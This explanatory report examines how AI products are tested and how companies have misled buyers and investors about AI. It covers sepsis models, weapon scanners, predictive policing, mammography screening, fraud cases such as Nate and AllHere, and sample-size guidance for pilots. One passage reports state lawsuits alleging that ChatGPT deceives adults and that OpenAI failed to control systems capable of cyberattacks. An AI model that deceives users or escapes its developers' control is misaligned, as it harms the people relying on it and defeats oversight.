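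To catch one case that would develop in the next 12 hours, staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The alert setting that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. All four health systems had retrained the model first, so the study doesn't show how well it works without retraining. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

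Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at a Massachusetts hospital group with its scores hidden from doctors while the group decided whether to use it. On 198,494 visits, its AUROC was 0.89 by the consensus definition of sepsis and 0.94 by one based on Medicare's rules. At the settings the researchers chose, 11.4% of alerts were right by the first definition but only 6.8% by the second, because the second counts fewer than half as many patients as having sepsis. A buyer shown only the 0.94 would not know that a smaller share of alerts were right by that definition.

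The AUROC also depends on which patients are in the test. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency department patients who then went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Giving such patients a low score is easy. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

In 2024 New York's police tried Evolv's AI weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. They released the results in a four-sentence statement, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The statement left out how long each scan took, how many officers the machines needed and how many riders refused to be scanned. The scanners found no guns and 12 knives, but the police would not say whether the knives were illegal or just pocket knives. City Hall said the pilot had "helped serve as a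 deterrent", amNewYork reported, but nobody compared those stations with stations without scanners.

The 118 false alarms made up 4.29% of scans, close to the 5% in the example above. If every knife set off an alarm, about 91% of the alarms were false. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* reports that an earlier trial at a city hospital produced false positives "85 percent of the time", which probably also means 85% of alarms. The subway's 4.29% is a share of scans, so the gap between it and the hospital's 85% is not evidence that the scanners improved.

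Because the scanners found no guns, the pilot provides almost no evidence of how well they detect them. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, there was a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 people scanned had one. Even at one in 1,000, the chance was 6%. Police could have measured the detection rate by sending officers through with unloaded guns in their bags. Who ran that test would also have mattered, since Fortune (2024) noted before the pilot that Evolv had been accused of doctoring software test results.

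In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Evolv had made false claims. According to the FTC, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went to 50%. Raising the sensitivity of almost any detector also produces more false alarms, so a vendor that quotes its best detection rate and its lowest false alarm rate may be describing two different settings. Evolv agreed to a settlement that allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

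### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold police forces daily lists of small areas where its software expected crime. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published by the news organisation The Markup in 2023, compared 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there in 2018 and found that fewer than 100 were right.

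The rate is low partly because the software made so many predictions. It made about 80 a day, while Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in nearly ten months, or about one a day. Unless several predictions matched the same crime, even a system that predicted every crime would have been right about 1.4% of the time. The share of crimes predicted is a fairer measure, and the software predicted 34 of the 336.

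The Markup (2023), in a separate account of its method, calls this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The matching was generous, accepting any crime of the right type within a 600-foot square during a shift of more than 11 hours. But many crimes are never reported to the police, so some predictions counted as wrong may have been right. A map of last year's crimes would have been a more useful comparison than darts, because crime clusters heavily. In Seattle, half of the reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks.

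City Journal reported that PredPol had predicted and prevented twice as much crime as human analysts, a claim that came from trials in Los Angeles. Some of the company's founders were among the researchers, but the trials assigned days at random to software or analysts. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* reports an average reduction in crime of 7.4%. In Pittsburgh, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) sent patrols to predicted hot spots covering 0.5% of the city and found a significant fall in serious violent crime. Crime forecasts can therefore be useful in a big city whose police act on them.

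Plainfield officials said the police had never used Geolitica's predictions to direct patrols, although the city had paid $20,500 for the first year and agreed to pay $15,500 for a second. But Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he trained officers to patrol the predicted areas and loved "our successes". A buyer who relied on that reference would have been misled about how the department used the software.

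### The assumption that products work

Raji and colleagues argue that even critics of AI usually assume it does what its makers say. Debates about fairness are about whether an accurate system treats groups equally, and guidelines on trust focus on how to get the public to accept it. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can pick good employees. Raji and colleagues say that if a product does not work, it has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

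After a television programme exposed cheating in English exams for British visas, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for somebody else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas although it could not check the results itself and had not yet asked an expert. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If that is the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, ETS falsely accused between about 340 and 10,000 people.

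The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces their classification of failures and warns that prior evaluation may miss faults that appear only in real use.

The researchers chose only failures for the paper's 283 cases, which they took from a list of incidents, so the cases show that AI products fail in many ways but not how often. The paper's argument also treats whether a product works as more of a yes-or-no question than it is. Epic's first model performed poorly by one definition of sepsis and respectably by another, and whether it is good enough for 12% of alerts to be correct depends on how much each false alert burdens the ward's staff.

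Assuming that AI does not work can also be a mistake. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of very intelligent systems "extremely premature", and AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. A buyer who was always this sceptical of AI would have rejected Epic's second model because of the first.

### Predicting what one person will do

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue more narrowly against software that predicts a person's future and then helps decide what happens to them, such as tools that advise on bail, loans, hiring and child protection. They reviewed 387 documents, found 47 such systems and studied eight closely. They conclude that such a system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids seven common flaws.

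One flaw is that a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A judge who sets higher bail for a defendant with a high risk score may make that person more likely to reoffend, and the score then looks accurate. Another is that the people in a tool's training data can differ from the people it is used on. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 places, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is more than ten times rarer than in those cases. If a given score meant a 20% risk in the original data but 2% locally, a court that detained everyone with that score would hold 50 people, instead of five, to prevent one violent crime.

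The remaining flaws are partly about justice. For example, people need a way to challenge decisions about them, but handling these challenges uses up the staff time that the software was meant to save. A Dutch system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and gave them no effective way to object.

The main reply is that somebody has to decide, and people predict badly too. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing experts with simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. Later reviews have mostly agreed. On this view, a bail tool that is wrong 35% of the time would be an improvement on a judge who is wrong 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues could answer that a judge's errors vary from case to case and a defendant can argue with a judge, while a tool used in hundreds of courts repeats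 the same error in all of them.

Their evidence on the limits of prediction has also weakened. They use Epic's first sepsis model to illustrate the claim that social outcomes can't be predicted accurately, but sepsis is a medical event a few hours away, not a social outcome years away. Epic's second model also predicts sepsis much better, so the limit came from the first product rather than the task. Predicting whether someone will commit a crime in the next two years is harder, and the sepsis results are no evidence that it has become easier.

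*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a milder position than Wang and colleagues. It proposes questions to ask before building a predictive tool, such as whether the data measure what matters. The two positions may be close in practice, since Wang and colleagues also allow a developer to justify a system. They differ when nobody can answer the questions, because Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so the buyer would not buy the system.

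Raji, Wang, Kapoor and others have since argued in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) for studying what happens when an organisation acts on predictions, not only whether the predictions come true.

### A product that passed

The Swedish mammography trial studied what happened when doctors used the software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening in 2021 and 2022. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

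Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Radiologists with AI had 44% less reading to do.

A product can pass a test and still be wrong about most of the people it helps to flag when the condition it looks for is rare. Based on the published figures, screening with AI found about 340 cancers among some 53,000 women and wrongly recalled about 790 others. About 30% of recalls were correct, compared with about 25% without AI.

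The improvement is also hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women developed a cancer between screenings (82 against 93), a difference that chance could explain. Since the groups were alike, some of the extra cancers were probably ones that the next screening would have found or that would never have caused harm. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI did not increase cancers between screenings by more than a fifth, but it has not shown that fewer women die.

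The trial had several advantages over the other tests. Half of the women got ordinary screening, so the researchers could measure what AI added, while the subway pilot had nothing to compare the scanners with. The researchers waited two years for missed cancers to appear, whereas in the subway pilot nobody searched the riders whom the scanners let through. The radiologists used the AI's results in their work, unlike Plainfield's police. The trial was registered in a public database and funded by cancer charities and public bodies, so the result did not depend on the vendor.

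Detecting breast cancer was also easier than predicting crime. The cancer is either present or absent at the time of the scan, and radiologists already find most cases. Geolitica was trying to predict future crimes from records that covered only reported ones.

The result may not carry over to every hospital. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so AI can't save a second reading. The Los Angeles police trials also used random assignment, but their results did not carry over to Plainfield. A hospital elsewhere would still need to run a smaller check on its own scans before relying on the software.

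### Which products get tested

Outside testers don't pick products at random. Suppose that 20 of 100 products on the market don't work, and that journalists and academics hear complaints about those 20 and test half of them, but test only one in ten of the others. They would test 10 products that don't work and 8 that do, so 56% of the tested products would fail, compared with 20% of all products.

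Selection can also make the failure rate among tested products lower than the rate across the whole market. A vendor confident in its product is more willing to let researchers run a trial, and a company whose pilot goes badly may drop the product without telling anyone. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than the opposite one, so the failure rate for the whole market could be higher or lower than the rate among tested products.

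Testers also need access to data. The Markup found Geolitica's predictions for 38 police departments on an unprotected server, but could test only Plainfield's because no other department gave it enough data on where officers had been. Plainfield's police hardly used the software. To estimate how often AI products work, testers would need a random sample of products on sale, including ones that nobody has complained about, and customers would have to share the data needed to test them.

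## Court and regulator files on false AI claims

Outside testers often can't get a vendor's data, but prosecutors and regulators can demand its emails, bank records and internal figures. Their files contain some of the most detailed accounts of how companies have misled investors and customers about AI.

A civil complaint or a criminal indictment contains only the authorities' allegations. Companies that settle usually neither admit nor deny the findings. A guilty plea or a verdict is much stronger evidence, but few AI cases have ended in one.

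### What the law requires

American securities law forbids false statements in the sale of shares, whether a start-up makes them to a few funds or a listed company makes them to the public. To break the law, the statement must be material, which Nisli explains as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, the seller must also have known that the statement was false or been reckless about whether it was true.

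Consumer law requires less proof than securities fraud law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a deceptive claim without proving intent, and it expects sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. If the founder of the invoice company advertises that the software reads 95% of invoices, and believes it but has never tested it, the claim could break consumer law without being securities fraud. A sincere forecast that the software will reach 95% next year normally breaks neither law.

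### What Nate's investors saw

Albert Saniger founded Nate in New York in 2018. When a shopper tapped "buy" at any online shop, Nate's app was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and card details, and place the order. Nate charged $1 for this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025), which regulates American investment markets, alleges in its complaint that Saniger raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed the purchases. It says contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere actually completed nearly all of them until late 2021. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges.

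One venture fund, which the SEC calls Investor A, read a pitch deck that described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention". As a check, one of its employees used the app to buy something from an online shop, and the purchase went through. The employee then asked Saniger how often the app failed and a person had to step in.

Saniger replied in February 2020 that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97% if Nate's users represented the whole world, and was above 99% on the sites its target customers used most. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. Investor A put in $4 million five weeks after Saniger's reply.

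A second fundraising round closed in June 2021 and raised about $34 million, including another $5.4 million from Investor A. That month an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero", and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to an investor. If the allegations are true, these events fit Stein's theory that managers have more reason to mislead when they are about to sell.

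### Why the checks missed the workers

Investor A asked the right question and tried the product, but the trial could not show whether software or a person was filling in the form, because a successful purchase looks the same either way. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers would complete the investors' orders quickly. According to Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault in *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, he also allegedly told the contractors to remove Nate from their social media profiles.

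A few inexpensive tests might have worked better. For example, an investor could have timed orders placed from an email address that Nate did not know. The Information, a technology news site, reported that ordinary customers' orders sometimes went through hours after they tapped "buy".

A test that placed many orders at once would have been harder to fake. Suppose ten workers handle investors' orders by hand, taking five minutes for each. A single test order looks quick, but 200 orders placed together would take them 100 minutes, while software could process many at the same time.

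Nate's labor costs were another clue. Saniger pitched a product that could handle 10,000 transactions a day, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded*. If each transaction took five minutes by hand, that would be 833 hours of work a day, enough for more than 100 people on eight-hour shifts. Prosecutors say Nate used hundreds of contractors, so an investor who saw the payments could have asked what those people did.

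Investors could also have asked for the record of how many orders the software had completed unaided. Nate had a dashboard with these figures, but Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret, according to the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. A refusal to share the record would have been a warning, as it was for the city IT director who turned down a similarly secretive vendor.

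Prosecutors say Nate bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the AI never became able to complete purchases consistently. Investors who checked whether Nate employed AI specialists would have been reassured, and Li's measure of AI staff would have counted Nate as a company that backed up its talk about AI.

### The news report and the prosecution

In June 2022 Malique Morris of The Information reported that workers in the Philippines had entered the data for a significant portion of Nate's 2021 transactions, citing two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices. Few people at Nate could have had that knowledge, because Saniger allegedly told the engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with other employees.

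Saniger then told investors that people helped only with tasks such as payment risk, training the AI and unusual purchases, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. But Nate could not complete its next fundraising round. It stopped processing payments and cut most of its staff, according to Gehan's *Coatue-Backed ‘AI’ Shopping Startup Nate Has Slashed Most Staff*. It dissolved in January 2023 and returned no money to shareholders.

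The SEC and federal prosecutors brought their cases in April 2025. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He agreed to come to the United States from Spain without contesting extradition, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond. The SEC's case took longer to start because the agency had to serve him with the papers in Spain under an international treaty. In June 2026 both cases were still at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November, so a trial was unlikely before 2027.

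Quinn Emanuel describes this as the first case over AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. The wording of Saniger's email may matter at trial. He gave his success rates for "the automation piece only" and attached conditions, so his lawyers could argue that he was not describing the share of orders completed without a person. The SEC says his answer implied that he was. Investor A could have followed up by asking how many of last month's orders a person had handled, although someone willing to lie could have lied about that too.

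### AllHere and the Los Angeles chatbot

Prosecutors allege that AllHere deceived its investors about its finances, and the company also left a large customer without a product. Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, founded AllHere in 2016 to reduce school absences, and it later sold chatbots to school districts. The Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft against her.

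Prosecutors allege that in the spring of 2021 Smith-Griffin told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million the previous year, including from contracts with the New York City and Atlanta school districts. They say it had earned $11,000 and the two contracts did not exist, according to Keierleber (2024), in *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors*. Anyone could have checked the contracts by calling the two districts. When investors and an outside accountant came across the discrepancies by accident, Smith-Griffin allegedly created an email address for a made-up financial consultant and used it to send forged documents to the largest investor.

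The Los Angeles school district, the country's second largest, had hired AllHere to build a chatbot named Ed for $6 million. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, presented it in March 2024 as a personal assistant for pupils and their families. The district shut it down within months, before most pupils could use it, because AllHere was collapsing. The district paid about $3 million for the chatbot.

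The fraud charges concern AllHere's finances, not its chatbot, Ed. A former employee told the news site The 74 that AllHere had struggled to build a "proper product" and had broken the district's rules on pupils' data, but the investors' losses do not show whether that is true. The district needed to know whether the chatbot worked and whether AllHere would survive. A good pilot would have answered only the first question. AllHere's accounts and customer list might have answered the second, since the company never had more than 31 customers, and only three of them brought in over $100,000.

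Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024 (Inner City Press, 2024). In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, the last development listed on Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*. The investigation has since widened. The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June, according to *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026). Prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned, and he denies wrongdoing.

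### Joonko and Builder.ai

Joonko sold software that matched job applicants with employers. In June 2024 the SEC and prosecutors charged its founder, Ilit Raz, with fraud. According to Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, the SEC says Raz falsely claimed that the platform used "seven different AI algorithms" and made up customer testimonials. The criminal indictment doesn't mention the AI claims. Prosecutors accuse Raz of raising about $27 million with lies about customers and revenue, backed by a forged bank statement and fictitious purchase orders. Investors could have discovered the false testimonials by calling the customers through their main switchboards, but calling contacts supplied by Joonko might not have worked.

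The well-known story that 700 Indian engineers posed as Natasha, the AI assistant of Builder.ai, is probably false. It spread on social media after Builder.ai, a London company that made custom apps, collapsed in May 2025. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, interviewed former engineers and concluded that nobody had posed as Natasha. The company had a team building real AI tools on top of other companies' language models, and its developers in India wrote customers' apps as ordinary programmers.

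The story was plausible because *The Wall Street Journal* had found in 2019 that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, relied mostly on human engineers while promoting its AI. Unlike the report about Nate, this one did not stop investors. Builder.ai raised most of its roughly $450 million after the report appeared.

There is better evidence that Builder.ai inflated its revenue. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company had cut its 2024 sales figure from $220 million to about $55 million. A lender seized $37 million from its accounts, and the company became insolvent. An auditor might have found the inflated revenue by comparing invoices with payments, but testing Natasha would not have revealed it.

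### The SEC's other cases

The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia claimed to use AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these claims false and misleading. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's order, Delphia had told its examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data in the way it advertised, but it kept making the claim until 2023. Clients could not have discovered from their returns that the claim was false, because a fund can do well or badly with or without AI.

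Authorities have treated similar claims quite differently. Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking restaurant orders, told investors that the system needed no human help, although people had to complete orders. The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025 without a fine, three months before it sued Saniger. Cohen and colleagues think the difference shows that the authorities have become tougher, but their law firm represented Presto. The alleged conduct also differs, because the authorities say Saniger took elaborate steps to hide the workers.

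Kubient said its AI software, KAI, prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, the company had no data to support this. Its founder and former chief executive pleaded guilty to fraud in a criminal case over the company's accounts, and a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. In April 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel, prosecutors indicted officers of another company, which sold AI for business automation, also over its finances.

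Some ordinary investment frauds use AI only to attract investors. Praetorian Group International raised about $198 million by selling memberships in an AI trading platform that did not exist. Nisli reports that a court sentenced its founder to 20 years in prison in February 2026. Investors did not need to understand AI to suspect Praetorian, because it promised guaranteed returns, which no trading system can deliver. In May the SEC (2026) sued Nathan Fuller, alleging that he raised about $12.3 million from some 150 people partly by promising to trade with AI "bots".

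### Products sold to the public

The FTC's cases deal more directly with whether a product works. In September 2024 it announced several together, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The product fits the idea of a credence good, because a customer may not discover that a legal document is badly drafted until there is a dispute.

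In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than chance. The detector had been trained mainly on academic writing, so it might have done much better on essays than on the web pages and marketing copy its customers wanted to check. A customer could have found this weakness by collecting 50 texts written by people, asking a chatbot for 50 more, and running all 100 through the detector. A detector with 53% accuracy would almost never get 90 or more right.

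Evolv's settlement over its weapon scanners also concerned performance claims, though its customers were schools rather than individual consumers. In several other FTC cases, the companies sold business schemes. Ascend Ecom, for example, told people that AI tools would help their online shops earn thousands of dollars a month.

### Lawsuits in the second half of 2026

The most prominent recent AI lawsuits are about whether a product is safe, not whether it is as capable as its maker says. In October 2026 several American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults (International Business Times, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children*, 2026). California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public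 nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

These are allegations, and they are almost the reverse of those against Nate. The states also accuse OpenAI of failing to control systems capable enough to carry out cyberattacks. A company that buys ChatGPT to read invoices can learn little from these allegations about how many invoices ChatGPT will read correctly.

Private investors have been suing too. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, counts 51 AI-related securities class actions over five years, most alleging that a company overstated its AI. Weiner, who leads a law firm's securities litigation practice, says many disputes are now about whether the AI makes the business more profitable, which corresponds to the last of the four questions about feasibility, and no longer about whether the AI exists. Such claims are harder to prove than Nate's alleged lies, because a company can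 truthfully say it uses AI and still lead investors to overestimate the benefits.

### What was false, and who found out

The table lists the main cases. The public record seldom shows everything that investors or customers tried, so the third column gives checks that might have exposed the false claims.

| Company | What was allegedly false | Check that might have worked | Who found out | Outcome |
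|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Technology | Timed orders from an unknown address | Insiders, who told a reporter | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| AllHere | Revenue and customers | A call to two school districts | Investors and an accountant, by accident | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Joonko | Customers, revenue and technology | Calls to customers through their switchboards | An investor who became suspicious | Founder charged |
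| Builder.ai | Revenue | An audit of sales and payments | The company's own review, reported by Bloomberg | Company insolvent |
| Delphia | Technology | A look at the data the model used | SEC examiners | Settled without admission |
| Workado | Accuracy | A trial on the customer's own texts | Independent testers | Settled |

Most of these checks, such as telephoning a school district or timing an order, require no technical knowledge. They do usually require a source of information that the vendor doesn't control. Investor A tested Nate through an account that Nate recognised, and the AllHere investors received explanations from a consultant whom Smith-Griffin had allegedly invented.

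Insiders and people with access to the accounts found most of the problems in these files. Technical experts may also catch false AI claims, but a fund that takes an expert's advice not to invest has no loss to report, and prosecutors may never hear of the company. The files therefore contain mostly cases in which the checks failed.

Some people who accuse a company of false claims stand to gain from the accusation. In early 2024 a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, accused the data company Innodata of exaggerating its use of AI. The shares fell 30%, and investors sued. Weiner points out that Innodata clearly does work in AI, so the fall in its share price does not show that the accusation was right.

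### Why AI is hard to vet

Tyler Shultz, who helped to expose the blood-testing company Theranos, said in October 2026 that companies can easily fake abilities they do not have and may never have (Constantin, 2026, *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are ‘likely illegal’*). He thinks it is very hard to tell something truly new from a "ChatGPT wrapper", a product that adds little to someone else's model. He wants investors to stop handing over $100,000 after a half-hour coffee, and says Theranos's investors were both victims and enablers because they checked so little.

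The Nate case supports Shultz's view that abilities are easy to fake. The problem with wrappers, products that add little to an existing AI model, is more about what the company is worth than what its product can do. Invoice software that adds little to ChatGPT may read a customer's invoices very well, so the buyer may not mind unless it charges far more than the model costs. Investors have more reason to care, because a rival could copy the software in a few weeks.

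Shultz also said that few laws govern AI, which makes it harder for employees to report problems, and that the confidentiality agreements many AI workers sign may be illegal. These obstacles matter to investors, who depended on insiders in Nate's case. Existing law already forbids lying to investors about AI, and the cases above needed no special AI statute. The gap Shultz describes is in protection for people who report AI risks other than fraud.

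### How far the cases generalise

The files show how deception works but not how common it is, because the rate of detection is unknown. If 1,000 start-ups raise money on AI claims and the authorities bring five cases, 50 start-ups may have lied with one in ten caught, or 500 with one in 100 caught. The rate is probably low for young private companies. Nisli explains that the SEC does not routinely review the material these companies show to investors, so a fraud can go unnoticed unless an investor or whistleblower comes forward.

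Weiner's 51 class actions are also an imperfect measure of how many companies mislead investors about AI. American investors file a little over 200 securities class actions a year, so AI cases were about one in 20 over five years. That share also depends on how many listed companies talk about AI and how much their shares fall. Many of the suits will end without a ruling on whether the claims were false.

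The companies in the files are also unusual because most of them failed. A founder who exaggerates, raises money and then builds the promised product may never face a complaint. Online shopping was very difficult for AI in 2020, but AI agents can now complete purchases on many websites. If Nate had stayed in business until now, its investors might never have learned how it processed its early orders.

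The files also include few cases of milder exaggeration. A vendor who quotes a flattering figure, such as top-5 accuracy, may mislead a buyer without saying anything false. Nisli notes that when a company overstates an ability it does have, the line between marketing and material misstatement becomes unclear. The cases are therefore most informative about outright invention, while buyers in the surveys and interviews more often describe products that do something, but less than they expected.

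Much of the evidence concerns false claims that technical knowledge would not have exposed. A machine learning specialist would have been no better placed than a fund manager to reject Joonko's forged bank statement or AllHere's false revenue figures, which the accountant caught. Expertise could have helped a little in Nate's case. A specialist in 2020 should have known that a success rate of 93% to 97% across the world's shopping sites was far beyond what published systems could do, and might have asked for proof. But the successful test purchase would still have looked convincing, and an expert could have concluded that Nate had made a technical advance.

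## Ways to check an AI product before paying

Nate's investor would have learned much more from a test that Nate could not recognise as a test. Buyers and investors can often run such a test without technical knowledge, as long as they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If they can't, they need an expert or a contract under which the vendor loses money when the product fails.

### A pilot, step by step

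Suppose a company receives 48,000 supplier invoices a year and is considering the invoice software, which costs £20,000 a year, or about 42p an invoice.

The company first needs test cases that the vendor has never seen. Someone with no stake in the purchase draws 300 invoices at random from the past few months, so that smudged and foreign ones turn up about as often as they do in normal work. Two clerks separately write down the right answers, then settle any disagreements. At five minutes per invoice for each clerk, this takes 50 hours in total and costs £1,250 at £25 an hour. A random draw will contain hardly any rare but expensive cases, such as duplicate invoices, so the company adds some known ones and scores them separately.

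Next, the buyer sets the pass mark, before the vendor has processed anything. Suppose processing an invoice by hand costs £2, and clerks get 2% wrong at a cost of £20 per mistake. An invoice then costs £2.40 on average. Software that costs 42p per invoice can get up to 9.9% wrong before it becomes more expensive ((2.40 − 0.42)/20), so the pass mark is about 90%. If each mistake cost £100, the pass mark would be about 96%. Someone outside the project also needs the power to stop the purchase if the software falls short. New York's transit authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a 100% error rate.

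Other clerks then process the same invoices in the usual way, and the person marking the answers should not know which came from the software. Without this comparison, a company might reject software that is right 93% of the time, not knowing that its clerks are right 91% of the time. The company should also measure how long each method takes, including checking, because the programmers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

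The last step is to count how often a person helped the software. If it got 190 of 200 invoices right, but the vendor's engineer stepped in on 30 of those 190, it got 160, or 80%, right on its own.

A vendor can inflate its pilot results by adjusting the software to the customer's sample invoices, for example by adding a special rule for each supplier. The customer can prevent this by holding back half the invoices and running them once, at the end. If several vendors compete, the customer should also retest the winner on new invoices, since the best of several scores is partly luck.

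Little direct evidence shows that companies that run pilots end up with better products. The main argument for pilots is that products have often done worse on customers' cases than their vendors claimed. A pilot can also give a buyer figures that no vendor could supply. The Massachusetts hospital group ran Epic's sepsis model with the scores hidden from doctors, and learned what share of alerts were right for its own patients before any doctor relied on one.

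### How many cases a pilot needs

A small pilot that goes perfectly proves less than it seems to. If a product fails on a share f of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row all succeed is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A product that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 test cases in a row. Twenty successes in 20 cases therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. As a rule of thumb, after n cases with no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

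| What the buyer wants to establish | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is below 14% | 20, with no failures |
| The failure rate is below 5% | 59, with no failures |
| The failure rate is below 1% | About 300, with no failures |
| A product sold as 95% accurate is really 90% accurate | About 150 |
| A 95% accurate product is better than 90% | About 185 |
| A 95% accurate product beats clerks who are 90% accurate | About 340 for each, on separate invoices |

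The last three rows assume a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning the buyer accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Suppose the vendor claims 95% accuracy and the company tests the product on 150 invoices. A 95% product gets seven or eight wrong on average, and a 90% product gets 15 wrong. If the company rejects the software at 13 or more mistakes, it will turn down a 95% product about 4% of the time and a 90% product about 75% of the time. (The 80% comes from an approximation, which is slightly too high here.) This rule accepts the vendor's claim unless the test gives strong evidence against it. A buyer who wants the vendor to prove that the product beats 90% needs the 185 cases in the next row.

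A buyer may need far fewer than 340 invoices if the clerks and the software process the same ones. If the clerks also get wrong every invoice that the software gets wrong, about 120 are enough.

A test that allows no failures will often reject good products. A product that fails on 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 300 cases without a failure. To allow one failure and still rule out a 1% failure rate, the buyer needs about 470 cases.

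Test cases are also less independent than they look. If the 300 invoices come from 30 suppliers, ten from each, the software may read all ten of one supplier's invoices correctly or misread all ten. With a correlation of 0.2 between results for invoices from the same supplier, the 300 give only about as much information as 107 independent ones (300/(1 + 9 × 0.2)).

Stopping when the results look good is just as misleading. A product that is 90% accurate gets all 20 answers in a batch right about 12% of the time. Over five batches, the chance of at least one perfect batch is nearly half, and a keen manager or a vendor may remember that batch.

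### Finding hidden workers

A log of human help will not include workers the vendor has not mentioned. The simplest way to look for them is to send a large batch of work at once, as Nate's investors could have done. The buyer can also estimate the number of workers from the delay. Suppose a buyer sends 480 invoices at once and the last one comes back after four hours. At five minutes each, typing them takes 40 hours, so finishing in four hours would take about ten people.

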